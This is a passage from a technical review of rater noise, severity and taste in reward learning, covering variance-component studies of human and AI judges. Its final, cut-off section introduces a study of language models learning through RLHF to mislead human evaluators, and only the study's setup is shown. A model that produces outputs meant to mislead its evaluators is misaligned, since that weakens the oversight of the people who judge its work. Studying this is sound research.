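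If tastes varied equally for every pair, the shrinkage would do little harm, because a reward model can rescale its scores. But raters probably differ more over some outputs than others, and the shrinkage can then change the ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of rater and three summaries of different lengths.

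| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but with a β of 1 it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. Against the long summary, for instance, types 2 and 3 each pick it 73% of the time and type 1 only 5% of the time. The strength of type 1's preference for the long summary has little effect on the win rate, because no rater can pick an output more than 100% of the time. A model that learns from the pooled labels will therefore rank the medium summary first.

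Even the level of noise can affect the ranking. In another of their examples, with two types of rater, halving β reverses how direct preference optimization ranks two answers, although the average rewards stay the same.

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to recover the average reward. They also propose an approximate correction to direct preference optimization, which requires each comparison to be paired with another from the same person. Two labels from the same rater provide some information about how much raters differ, which single labels do not.

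### Telling a noisy rater from an unusual one

Comparing two raters' discriminations requires pairs that both have judged. Suppose Ana and Ben label the same pairs, all with the same reward gap. Ana picks the better output 88% of the time and Ben 73% of the time, so their log-odds are about 2 and 1. Because the gap is the same for both, Ana's discrimination β is about twice Ben's, even though we don't know the gap's size. If they had labelled different pairs, Ben's lower accuracy could be due to harder pairs rather than a lower β.

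As with severity, the overlap can be indirect, through other raters or through outputs that appear in several pairs. Random assignment also helps, if each rater has enough labels. Shejole and colleagues simulated 25,000 comparisons of 200 items and divided the comparisons among 500 to 8,000 workers. Every method they tested ranked the items less accurately as labels per worker fell from 50 to about three.

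This comparison of Ana and Ben assumes that neither has tastes of their own. Suppose that at a reward gap of 1, Ben picks the panel's preferred output only 65% of the time. Ben might have a β of 0.61 and no particular tastes, in which case he would repeat a choice 54% of the time. Or he might have a β of 1 and tastes that vary from pair to pair with a variance of 4, in which case he would repeat a choice 72% of the time. Unless raters judge some pairs more than once, a β for each rater therefore measures how closely the rater follows the panel, which depends on both carelessness and unusual taste.

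One precaution is to limit how far the estimates can move. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* fits a slope and an offset for each clinician but keeps the slopes between 0.5 and 2. This is meant to remove some noise from the labels while preserving most of the differences between clinicians' preferences.

### Tasks, feedback types and the unit of reward

Differences in β between tasks are harder to estimate, because two tasks have no outputs in common. Suppose raters pick the better of two programs 88% of the time and the better of two poems 73% of the time. The log-odds are about 2 for programs and 1 for poems. The raters' β may be twice as high for programs, or the programs may differ twice as much in quality as the poems. The label probabilities depend only on β times the reward gap, so both explanations fit equally well.

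Separating label noise from differences in reward gaps between two tasks requires a unit of reward that is the same in both tasks. One option is to give raters a known reward to pursue in each task, as Ghosal and colleagues did in their grid world. Another is to assume that outputs vary equally in quality on every task and scale the rewards to match, but this assumption is hard to check. Comparing training stages raises the same problem, because reward gaps can change as the model improves.

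Measured features of the outputs offer a partial solution. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* estimates how features of two answers affect a judge's vote, and a citation is the same unit for every type of question. If all the features mattered half as much on one type of question, lower discrimination would be a natural explanation, but if only citations mattered less, judges probably value them less there.

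β is easier to compare across feedback types than across tasks, because raters can give both types of feedback on the same outputs. Suppose a rater's log-odds of preferring A to B are 2, and their log-odds of giving a thumbs up are 1 higher for A than for B. If both types of feedback reflect the same reward, and position bias is negligible, β is twice as high for comparisons as for thumbs-up ratings.

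Girard and colleagues tested an assumption of this kind with their two questions about the same clips. If one question had merely made listeners more consistent, the strengths of all six systems would have changed by the same factor, but they did not (p < 0.001). For example, Deepgram's system had a 55% chance of beating an average system on human-likeness but only a 40% chance on conversational preference. A change in β can move a system's chance of winning closer to 50% or further away, but not across it. The result is not surprising, because the two questions concern different qualities. A comparison and a rating of the same quality might well pass the test, but an analyst should run it before using a single β to describe the difference between them.

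An analyst can find out whether a rater is relatively better at one task than another even without a common unit. Suppose Ana and Ben judged the same pairs, and Ana's log-odds are 2 on programs and 1 on poems, while Ben's are 1 on both. Ben's β is then half of Ana's on programs and equal to hers on poems, whatever the reward gaps are. Like the generalized Rasch model, the combined model has no term for this interaction between rater and task. A developer needs only the ratio of the two βs on programs to decide which rater should label them, although we still can't tell whether Ana is worse at judging poems or the poems are closer in quality.

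## What studies of human and AI raters have measured

Fitting the full combined model requires raters who label the same outputs more than once, on several tasks and with several types of feedback. Each existing study has only some of these data, and studies of people rarely include repeated labels. AI judges can score every output several times for a few hundred dollars, so the most complete estimates are for AI judges.

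### Disagreement in language inference

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses VariErr, a dataset of 500 natural language inference items. For each item, an annotator reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled the items and explained each label in writing. Two months later, the same four reviewed the pooled labels and explanations blind and marked which were valid.

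The dataset includes repeat labels of the same items by the same people, which preference data usually lack, although these are not reward labels. Chew and colleagues used it to fit three models. The table gives the variances on the log-odds scale.

| Source of variance | Label differs from the consensus | Annotator later rejects their own label | Reviewer approves a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
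| Person who gave the label | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| Trial | 0.05 | Not included | Not included |
| Person who reviewed the label | Not included | Same person | 1.16 |
| Pairing of labeler and reviewer | Not included | Not included | 0.23 |

In the first model, every item has one right answer, the consensus label, and any other label is an error. Errors depended mostly on the item. An average annotator had an 18% chance of an error on an average item. The chance rose to 32% if the item was one standard deviation harder than average, and to 23% if instead the annotator was one standard deviation more error-prone.

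Chew and colleagues then looked for features that made items hard. Sentence length and shared vocabulary explained almost nothing, but ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. That figure should be interpreted cautiously because they identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, and items on which people disagree will have more labels that differ from the consensus.

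They interpret the trial variance of 0.05 as evidence that annotators are inconsistent over time. This seems doubtful, because the model appears to have one term per trial, shared by all annotators and items. Like the occasion component in generalizability theory, such a term would measure whether everyone made more errors in one trial than in another, not how often an annotator contradicted their own earlier label.

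### When each annotator sets the standard

The second model ignores the consensus and counts a label as an error if the annotator who gave it rejected it in the review. The variance between items falls to almost zero, and the variance between annotators rises from 0.09 to 1.41. An average annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, but an annotator one standard deviation above average would reject 21%, and one a standard deviation below average only 2%. Ambiguity is now associated with about one-third lower odds of an error. Annotators apparently stood by their readings of ambiguous items even when others read them differently.

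Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in VariErr mainly reflects stable differences between annotators. But annotators reviewed their own labels, so the 1.41 could arise because some labelled less carefully or because some reviewed more strictly.

The third model helps to tell these apart because it covers 7,710 decisions about whether a label was valid, including decisions about other people's labels. Those decisions depended heavily on who was reviewing the label (1.16) and hardly at all on who had given it (0.02). The 1.41 therefore probably reflects how strictly people reviewed labels more than differences in how they had labelled. This strictness is called severity in the facet models, and it is weak evidence of whether annotators hold different views of particular items.

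Chew and colleagues meant the third model to help choose between assuming a shared truth and assuming individual truths. If the item variance is much larger than the others, disagreement comes from hard items, and a single truth is a reasonable assumption. If labelers and labeler-reviewer pairings vary much more than items, some annotators consistently accept one another's reasoning and reject other people's, so individual truths fit better. They read their results as favouring individual truths, but by their own criterion the evidence is mixed, because the labeler and pairing variances (0.02 and 0.23) are both smaller than the item variance (0.94). The pairing variance is the most direct evidence that people interpret items differently, and it is modest. As they acknowledge, it could also arise because two people share a shortcut, such as relying on overlapping words.

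### What four annotators and a validation round can support

A variance estimated from four people is very imprecise. Even if we knew each reviewer's strictness exactly, and strictness were normally distributed in the population of reviewers, the 95% interval for its variance would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. For the estimate of 1.16, that is 0.37 to 16. The results are reasonable evidence that these four people differed in strictness, but they give only a very rough idea of how much the reviewers in a new group would differ.

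In four of the 16 pairings of labeler and reviewer, people reviewed their own labels. If everyone tends to approve their own work, this alone would create some pairing variance. A separate term for self-review would remove the problem.

The main limitation is that annotators in the second round validated labels instead of giving them again. Someone who first chose "neutral" may accept that label two months later but choose "contradiction" if asked afresh, because both seem defensible. Reading the explanation may also persuade them to accept the label. How often people reject their own labels is therefore a poor substitute for how often they would change them if they labeled the item again, which is the rate we need to separate rater taste from noise.

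### OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish worked with data closer to reward learning, from a 2020 OpenAI project that trained models to summarize text using human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 "policies", which included earlier versions of the models, human writers, and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. The dataset has 6,312 ratings. The paper gives 639 as the number of summaries in one place and as the number of articles in another, so the exact design is unclear.

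At least two people had rated 371 of the summaries. Weighted kappa measures their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low partly because most raters gave many 7s. When nearly all scores are the same, chance agreement is high and observed agreement can exceed it only slightly.

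Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but when they disagreed, it was usually by two points or more (22.6% of the time overall). The instructions may explain this, because they capped the score at 5 if a summary contained anything that was not in the article. If only one rater noticed such a detail, the two could easily give scores of 5 and 7. That disagreement would come from differences in attention rather than in severity or taste.

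The Rasch analysis placed most raters near average severity. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also had widely spaced thresholds for many policies, which indicates that this rater preferred the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each policy separately, so each rater has up to 19 severity estimates. These varied a good deal, but many came from few ratings, so it is hard to know how much of the variation was real.

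### Changed rankings and the missing policy facet

The Rasch correction changed the ranking of policies. On raw averages, T5 came first and another model second, both trained on example summaries, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to some policies having had harsher raters than others.

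That explanation is uncertain. Most raters who scored an article scored all 19 summaries of it, so a harsh rater would lower every policy's average by a similar amount, and correcting for severity should not change the ranking much. A simpler statistical model with no rater terms also produced part of the change, moving the best human-feedback model from third to second.

Fitting each policy separately may account for some of the rest. Each fit has its own zero point, so the estimates for two policies are comparable only if something links the zero points. In a joint model, the shared raters would link them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with policy as a facet but could not estimate it.

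A likely reason is that each summary belongs to only one policy, so the data cannot separate the policy's effect from the effects of its summaries. An analyst could avoid this problem by leaving out the policy facet, fitting all the summaries together, and then averaging the estimated quality of each policy's summaries. This would also test whether the new ranking holds up. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their analysis as a proof of concept, and it is more convincing as evidence about raters than about which policy was best.

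### Offsets and slopes in chatbot ratings

*PEBS* used data from far more raters, the 1,394 people in PRISM who scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences predicted how good each answer was. The researcher then converted these predictions into scores in three ways and tested each on ratings not used in the fitting.

| Conversion from reward to score | Typical prediction error, in points |
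|---|---|
| One line for all raters | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.7 |
| A separate line for each rater, moved toward the average | 23.3 |

The last method lowered the error by 8.6%, and by 9.7% on the harm ratings in PluriHarms. Raters' characteristics could not have replaced the individual lines. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was clearly related to the offsets, and it accounted for 1.8% of their variance.

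A rater's line has an offset, which corresponds to severity (how high or low they tend to score), and a slope, which is related to discrimination. To see which mattered more in these data, the researcher shuffled the reward predictions so that they carried no information. Much of the improvement remained, so it must have come from the offsets. Correcting the slopes added a smaller gain.

Correcting for each rater's line did not help predict which of two answers a rater preferred. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without the correction, because applying the same upward-sloping line to both answers cannot change their order. The offsets may also reflect answer quality as well as severity. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so a person who asked easy questions could have given high scores because the answers were good. The remaining error of 23 points combines taste, slips and the reward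 model's mistakes.

### AI judges on a safety benchmark

AI judges make it practical to vary several facets at once. Messing (2026) did this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using AILuminate, a benchmark of whether chatbots answer dangerous requests safely. Four chatbots answered 36 prompts, giving 141 usable items. Three AI judges marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using several wordings of the instructions and repeating each judgment.

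| Source | Share of the variance of the benchmark's average score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% |
| Instruction wording-by-judge | 12.4% |
| Each other source | Under 5% |

The three sources that involve the judge add up to 73%. Leaving out any one judge gave a total between 68% and 83%, so no single unusual judge was responsible. The wording of the instructions had almost no effect on average, but its effect varied between judges.

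These shares describe the average score over the whole benchmark and would be very different for a single label. Averaging over the 141 items does not reduce the effect of a judge who is lenient on all of them, but it greatly reduces the effect of a judge's unusual view of one item. Messing's formula therefore divides the judge variance by three, the number of judges, and the item-by-judge variance by 423, the number of items times the number of judges. Without these divisions, the item-by-judge variance in a single label is about 54 times the judge variance. The choice of judge is the main concern for a company comparing average safety scores, but judges' disagreements about particular answers matter much more for a developer who trains on individual labels.

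The choice of items also affects the shares. About 94% of the judgments were "safe", and the disagreement was concentrated in a few borderline answers. A benchmark with more borderline answers would probably have larger item and item-by-judge variances.

Messing found the same problem with averages in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Three AI judges scored 4,676 of these contests with five wordings of the instructions. With one judge and one wording, a 95% interval calculated from the number of contests alone was roughly right for 100 contests, but for 2,000 it contained the panel's average only 78% of the time. More data narrowed the interval around that judge's average without bringing it closer to the panel's. Averaging over all the judges and wordings also raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges gave ratings.

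### An audit of twelve AI essay markers

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most informative study of single labels. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve AI judges from four companies each scored the same 977 essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, with no missing scores. The essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The project cost about $460.

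| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay question | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge (severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-question | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge-by-essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Each judge scored the essays more than once, so the table separates the judge-by-essay component, which corresponds to rater taste, from noise between runs. Taste accounts for about 65% of their combined variance. When two of these judges rank a pair of essays differently, a lasting difference in how they read those essays usually explains the disagreement better than chance does.

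As in Kishore's simulation, agreement between runs of one judge overstates how reliable the scores are. On essays that answer the same question, two runs of one judge would have a correlation of about 0.90, compared with about 0.72 for runs of two different judges. If each essay went to a different judge, the dependability of a single score would fall to 0.59, because differences in the judges' severity would then affect the ranking too.

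Severity was the largest rater effect. Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points higher on average than the human reference scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. All 12 judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not detect the 219-point difference between these two.

To find out whether this is unusual, Sunkavalli used ASAP, a set of English essays each scored by two trained people. The two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the most lenient and harshest AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. Some of this difference is expected, because 11 judges tend to have wider extremes than two people, but the standard deviation of severity, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large among the judges. The human figure comes from one pair of raters for each set of essays,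 and they had trained on the same rubric, so severity might vary more among untrained crowdworkers, as it did among the AI judges.

### How stable the judges were

Repetition noise depended heavily on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is and is unrelated to the temperature in the Boltzmann model. The main study used a temperature of 0.7. Setting it to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge, but changed severity little, by at most nine points. The 7.8% for repetition therefore partly reflects the experimenter's choice of temperature, while severity depends mainly on the judge and its instructions.

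Changing the model did alter severity. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company, average scores moved by more than chance could explain. They rose by 45 and 125 points in two cases and fell by 19, 71 and 133 points in the others. Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would leave agreement with people unchanged, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. Upgrading a judge halfway through collecting labels is therefore in effect a change of rater.

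The rubric's wording also affected which judges were harsher, at least for the English essays. When the judges used a paraphrased rubric, their order from lenient to harsh stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed more for the English ones (0.56). Replacing the five-part ENEM rubric with a single overall score made some judges considerably harsher and others more lenient.

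Severity may also vary with essay quality. On the ENEM essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because an essay with a very low human score has often been scored too low by its rater. ASAP has a second human rater, which allows a fairer test. In that test, the judges still favoured weak essays in two of the four sets, but the third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse. A single correction for severity would therefore work for some tasks and not for others.

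Two other predictions failed. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change which judge agrees best with people, and the changes were no larger than chance would produce. Averaging a judge's repeated scores did not make them as accurate as a second trained person's scores, except on one of four sets of English essays.

Halo is the tendency for a rater's overall impression to influence all of their sub-scores, which matters for rewards built from rubrics with several criteria. The planned comparison suggested that AI judges had slightly more halo than people. But when Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays, no judge had more halo than the more affected of the two people. Asking for each sub-score separately roughly halved the halo.

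The ENEM results have other limits. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody knows how many people gave them or how consistent those people were. All the judges ran on one company's platform and had to answer without explaining their reasoning first. Sunkavalli also chose the essays to cover a range of human scores, which affects the essay component and therefore every share in the table.

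### Other studies of AI raters

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* compared how two trained people and seven AI models scored the same 120 essays, written in Chinese by 30 students. Severity varied less among the AI models than between the two people, but the models disagreed more about which essays were better. With two raters and two essays of each type per student, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. Each rater scored each essay only once, so the study cannot separate a rater's taste from noise.

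Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a severity scale set by people and found that all nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly stricter about what counts as hateful. Severity also depended on the group a comment targeted, in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. The researchers collected one response per comment, so their residual includes noise between runs.

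Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to eight people and 17 AI judges who had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. They also measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion deviated from the model's predictions, and these deviations correlated at only 0.15 between the groups. AI judges had more trouble than people did in assessing a summary's consistency with its source, and less trouble in assessing its coherence. The low correlation between deviations is partly to be expected, because an average over eight people is noisy. Still, it suggests that a developer cannot assume AI judges and people are unreliable on the same labels.

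### Comparing the shares

The table lists the studies that estimated variance components. For the language inference and Chinese essay data, the shares are calculated from the published variances, using the conventional noise variance of 3.29 for yes-or-no labels. The ranges cover two types of essay. Rows may not add up to 100% because some studies have further components.

| Data | Raters | Output | Rater | Rater-by-output | Residual |
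|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference, label differs from consensus | 4 people | 14% | 2% | Part of residual | 83% |
| Language inference, reviewer approves a label | 4 people | 17% | 21% | Part of residual | 58% |
| Chinese essays | 2 people | 68–79% | 8–13% | Part of residual | 12–18% |
| Chinese essays | 7 AI models | 50–56% | 0–4% | Part of residual | 30–40% |
| ENEM essays | 12 AI models | 60% | 17% | 14% | 8% |
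| Safety benchmark, average score | 3 AI models | 21% | 44% | 17% | Under 1% |

The three essay rows are the easiest to compare because they all describe single ratings in points. In each, severity accounts for less of the variance than the rater-by-output and residual components together. Severity cancels in comparisons between outputs, but the other two components remain. Only the ENEM study separates those two, and its raters were all AI models. None of these studies measures how much of the disagreement between people is taste and how much is noise.

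Averaging the shares across studies would be a mistake. The safety benchmark's figures are for an average over many labels, which makes severity look much more important than it is in a single label. In the language inference data, the residual has a fixed variance by convention, so its share is large whenever the other components are small. The output component in those data measures how often an item leads to errors or rejections, which is different from the quality of an essay.

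Like the generalizability coefficient, the shares depend on how much the outputs differ in quality. Dividing the severity component by the sum of the rater-by-output and residual components avoids this problem, because the ratio does not include the output component. The ratio is about 0.76 for the ENEM judges and 0.7 for the two people who scored Chinese essays, but less than 0.1 for the seven AI models that scored the same essays.

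The two panels of AI judges still differ greatly on a fairer measure, possibly because they were prepared differently. The models that scored the Chinese essays first saw sample answers for each level of the scale, which would tend to make their severity more similar, while the ENEM judges had only a written rubric. A developer could test this explanation by giving the same judges the rubric with and without samples. Even with the samples, the severity of the models that scored the Chinese essays varied between essay questions, which accounted for a further 7% to 14% of the variance.

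Finally, the size of each variance component depends on which conditions the researcher includes. Messing also analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models that needs no judge. Across four wordings of the instructions, the components involving wording made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording did not ask for a letter, and many answers were cut off before giving one. Messing excluded it as a different task. Including it and marking those answers wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

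## Differences between feedback types, tasks and training stages

Agreement between raters often changes when a developer replaces ratings with comparisons, moves to a new task or starts labelling a newer model's outputs. This may reflect a change in noise, but agreement also depends on how often raters can call a tie, how far apart the outputs are in quality, and whether raters make the same mistakes.

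### Ratings and comparisons of the same outputs

Isolating the effect of feedback type requires the same people to both rate and compare the same outputs. Bansal and colleagues had 13 people rate the chatbot answers and 13 others compare them, so the low agreement between the human ratings and comparisons (41%) partly reflects differences between the groups.

Their AI data avoid that problem because one model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, gave both types of label. Its ratings and comparisons matched on 42% of about 42,000 pairs, only slightly more than the 38% expected from two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions of wins and ties. The two answers' ratings were equal in 57% of pairs, and the comparisons ended in a tie in 47%. The comparison ties are also hard to interpret, because the researchers asked for each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the model's choice flipped.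 A tie could therefore reflect either position bias or equal quality.

Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for two answers shown side by side. These scores agreed with the separate ratings on only 42% of 500 pairs, so moving from separate to joint ratings changed the labels about as much as moving to comparisons did. The researchers suggest that raters may notice different qualities when they see two answers together. But ordinary rater inconsistency could also produce this much disagreement, and only repeating the separate ratings would show how much of it comes from the rating format.

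*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* has a better design. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, both compared and rated the 50 paintings in their category. The researchers then turned each expert's ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs that the expert had compared directly. Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.37 for the comparisons and 0.31 for the ratings. All five experts in a category agreed on 42% of pairs when comparing and 29% when rating.

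This difference is not necessarily noise. As with the clinicians' ratings in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, experts who use the scale differently will disagree about ties even if they rank the paintings identically. The order of the tasks could also have helped the comparisons, because every expert rated all the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break.

Each expert compared 30 pairs twice and made the same choice between 78% and 93% of the time, depending on the expert. A similar figure for repeated ratings would show whether the experts were less consistent when rating than when comparing.

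*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) found a much closer match between forms. Annotators saw two chatbot answers together, rated each from 1 to 5 and then chose between them. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But annotators chose just after rating the answers, and probably wanted to be consistent. The correlation was also calculated after the researchers had averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart. This processing raised agreement (weighted kappa) from 0.49 to 0.84, so the correlation for single labels was probably well below 0.90.

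When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the combined preference still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences in quality. This is a different problem from occasion noise, where the same rater would answer differently on another day.

### Translators who mark errors

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) shows one way that seeing two outputs together may reduce noise. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same end points as kappa.

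| Form | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better of two translations produced hardly more agreement than judging them separately, but marking errors side by side produced a clearer gain. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. A translator who catches a shared error in only one translation may rank the two incorrectly, while missing it or penalizing it in both leaves the ranking correct.

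Consistency also rose, from 27% to 47%, for pairs of translations that never appeared side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the translators' standards. Practice could also explain the rise, because the separate judgments date from 2023 and the others from 2024.

These studies suggest that comparisons produce slightly more agreement than ratings, but they don't show that β is higher for comparisons. The quality of the resulting reward model doesn't show this either. In the simulations in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, comparable noise harmed reward models trained on ratings and comparisons more than those trained on descriptions. A developer could mistake that difference in the learning method for a difference between raters.

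### Why a demonstration's beta is on another scale

Ratings and comparisons can at least concern the same two outputs. A demonstration's β depends on how many alternatives the analyst assumes.

Suppose one option is worth 1, all the others are worth 0, and a person picks the best option 73% of the time. This implies a β of 1 if there is one alternative, and 1 + ln 999, or about 7.9, if there are 999. In both cases, the person's choices are worth 0.27 less than the best option on average. So a β of 7.9 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons doesn't mean that the person demonstrates more carefully than they compare.

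The analyst also has to decide which alternatives count as different. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with paths around an obstacle. When people could choose one good path on the left or one on the right, 47.5% went left. Another group had two more paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path. The Boltzmann model treats every path as a separate option, so it predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. The difference from the prediction was significant, although the group had only 37 people. People seem to treat similar paths as roughly one option, so an analyst who lists thousands of near-identical paths will misjudge how surprising a demonstration is.

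Researchers define the choice in a demonstration in different ways. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that the set of options for a demonstration may be infinite, and treats feedback as orderings instead. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models a demonstration as a series of choices of single actions. *MAVRL* (2026) does something similar in its simulations, but its β for demonstrations multiplies the total future reward that an action makes possible. A separate β for comparisons applies to short segments of behaviour. A β from one of these models has no direct counterpart in another.

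Average shortfall is easier to compare because it is measured in units of reward. It still depends on what the options are worth, so the fairest test is to give people the same few options in both forms.

### Noise rates by task

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published noise rates for several tasks. It defines a noisy label as one that disagrees with a reference, such as an expert's preference.

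| Task | Source of the labels | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, chatbot questions | People | 19–37% |
| MT-Bench, chatbot questions | AI raters | 15–34% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI raters | 22–36% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | AI raters | 22% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Reward models | 21–27% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | AI raters | About 28–30% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reward models | 26% |
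| WebGPT, answers to questions | Reward models | 35% |
| Meta's helpfulness and safety data | AI raters | About 41% |
| Meta's helpfulness and safety data | Reward models | 36–37% |

Only one row describes people, so the table cannot show how human noise varies between tasks. The ranges within a task are also wide, perhaps because studies count ties differently. In Bansal and colleagues' human data, excluding pairs that either form marked as a tie raised agreement between the two forms from 41% to 66%.

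A noise rate rises if raters are less careful, if their tastes differ from those of the people who supplied the reference labels, if the reference labels contain errors, or if the outputs are close in quality. For AI raters and reward models, it also includes the model's errors in predicting what people want.

Gao and colleagues showed in simulations how much the noise rate can depend on how close the outputs are. They trained one reward model for Reddit summaries and another for Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, treated the models' scores as the truth, and added Boltzmann noise. A temperature (1/β) of 0.9 produced a noise rate of 20% for summaries. For dialogues, a temperature of 0.53 produced the same rate, and interpolating between their settings suggests that 0.9 would have produced about 27%.

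For noise rates from 5% to 45%, the temperature was always 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for summaries as for dialogues. We would expect a nearly constant ratio if the score gaps between summaries were about 1.7 times as large as those between dialogues. Even that difference in gaps may be weak evidence about the tasks, because the two reward models have no common unit of reward.

When Gao and colleagues trained language models on the simulated labels, the noise rate mattered much more than the type of noise. Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. None of the noise types consistently favoured a particular kind of output, so the result does not extend to biases such as a preference for long answers.

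### How the choice of pairs changes agreement

More recent agreement figures for human raters vary widely by domain. Agreement was 0.49 for the raw preferences between chatbot answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 0.37 for the paintings and 0.24 for choices between translations. These are three different coefficients, and the first gives partial credit for near misses, so the exact order means little. Still, it seems odd that experts agreed more about the beauty of paintings than about the quality of translations.

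The choice of pairs could explain why the translators agreed less than the painting experts, even if both groups were equally good at telling differences in quality. Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality to make the test harder. The painting researchers chose works from three tiers (good, medium and poor), so many of their pairs had a clear winner.

Filtering data makes the remaining labels more consistent without improving the raters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices less often when they had called one answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. A developer who compares filtered labels on one task with unfiltered labels on another will find a difference in noise that the filter created.

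### The shrinking reward gap

Training changes which pairs raters compare, even if nobody intends it to, because a better model more often gives two good answers. The table shows the effect on raters whose β stays at 1 while the reward gap shrinks. The last column gives the β that an analyst would report if they assumed the gap was still 2.

| True reward gap | A rater picks the better output | Two raters agree | β the analyst reports |
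|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 51% | 0.125 |

When the gap falls from 2 to 0.5, agreement falls from 79% to 53%, and β appears to have dropped to a quarter of its value even though the raters have not changed. Asking each rater to judge the pairs twice would not reveal the mistake, because a rater's agreement with their own earlier choice falls by the same amount.

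Meta attributed the near-ties among its Llama 2 labels to a shrinking gap in quality between the outputs being compared. If that is the cause, retraining the raters will not help much, but choosing outputs that differ more might.

### Evaluators' errors before and after training

Training can also make outputs harder to judge correctly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. A model either chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, or wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and were not told whether the output came from before or after RLHF.

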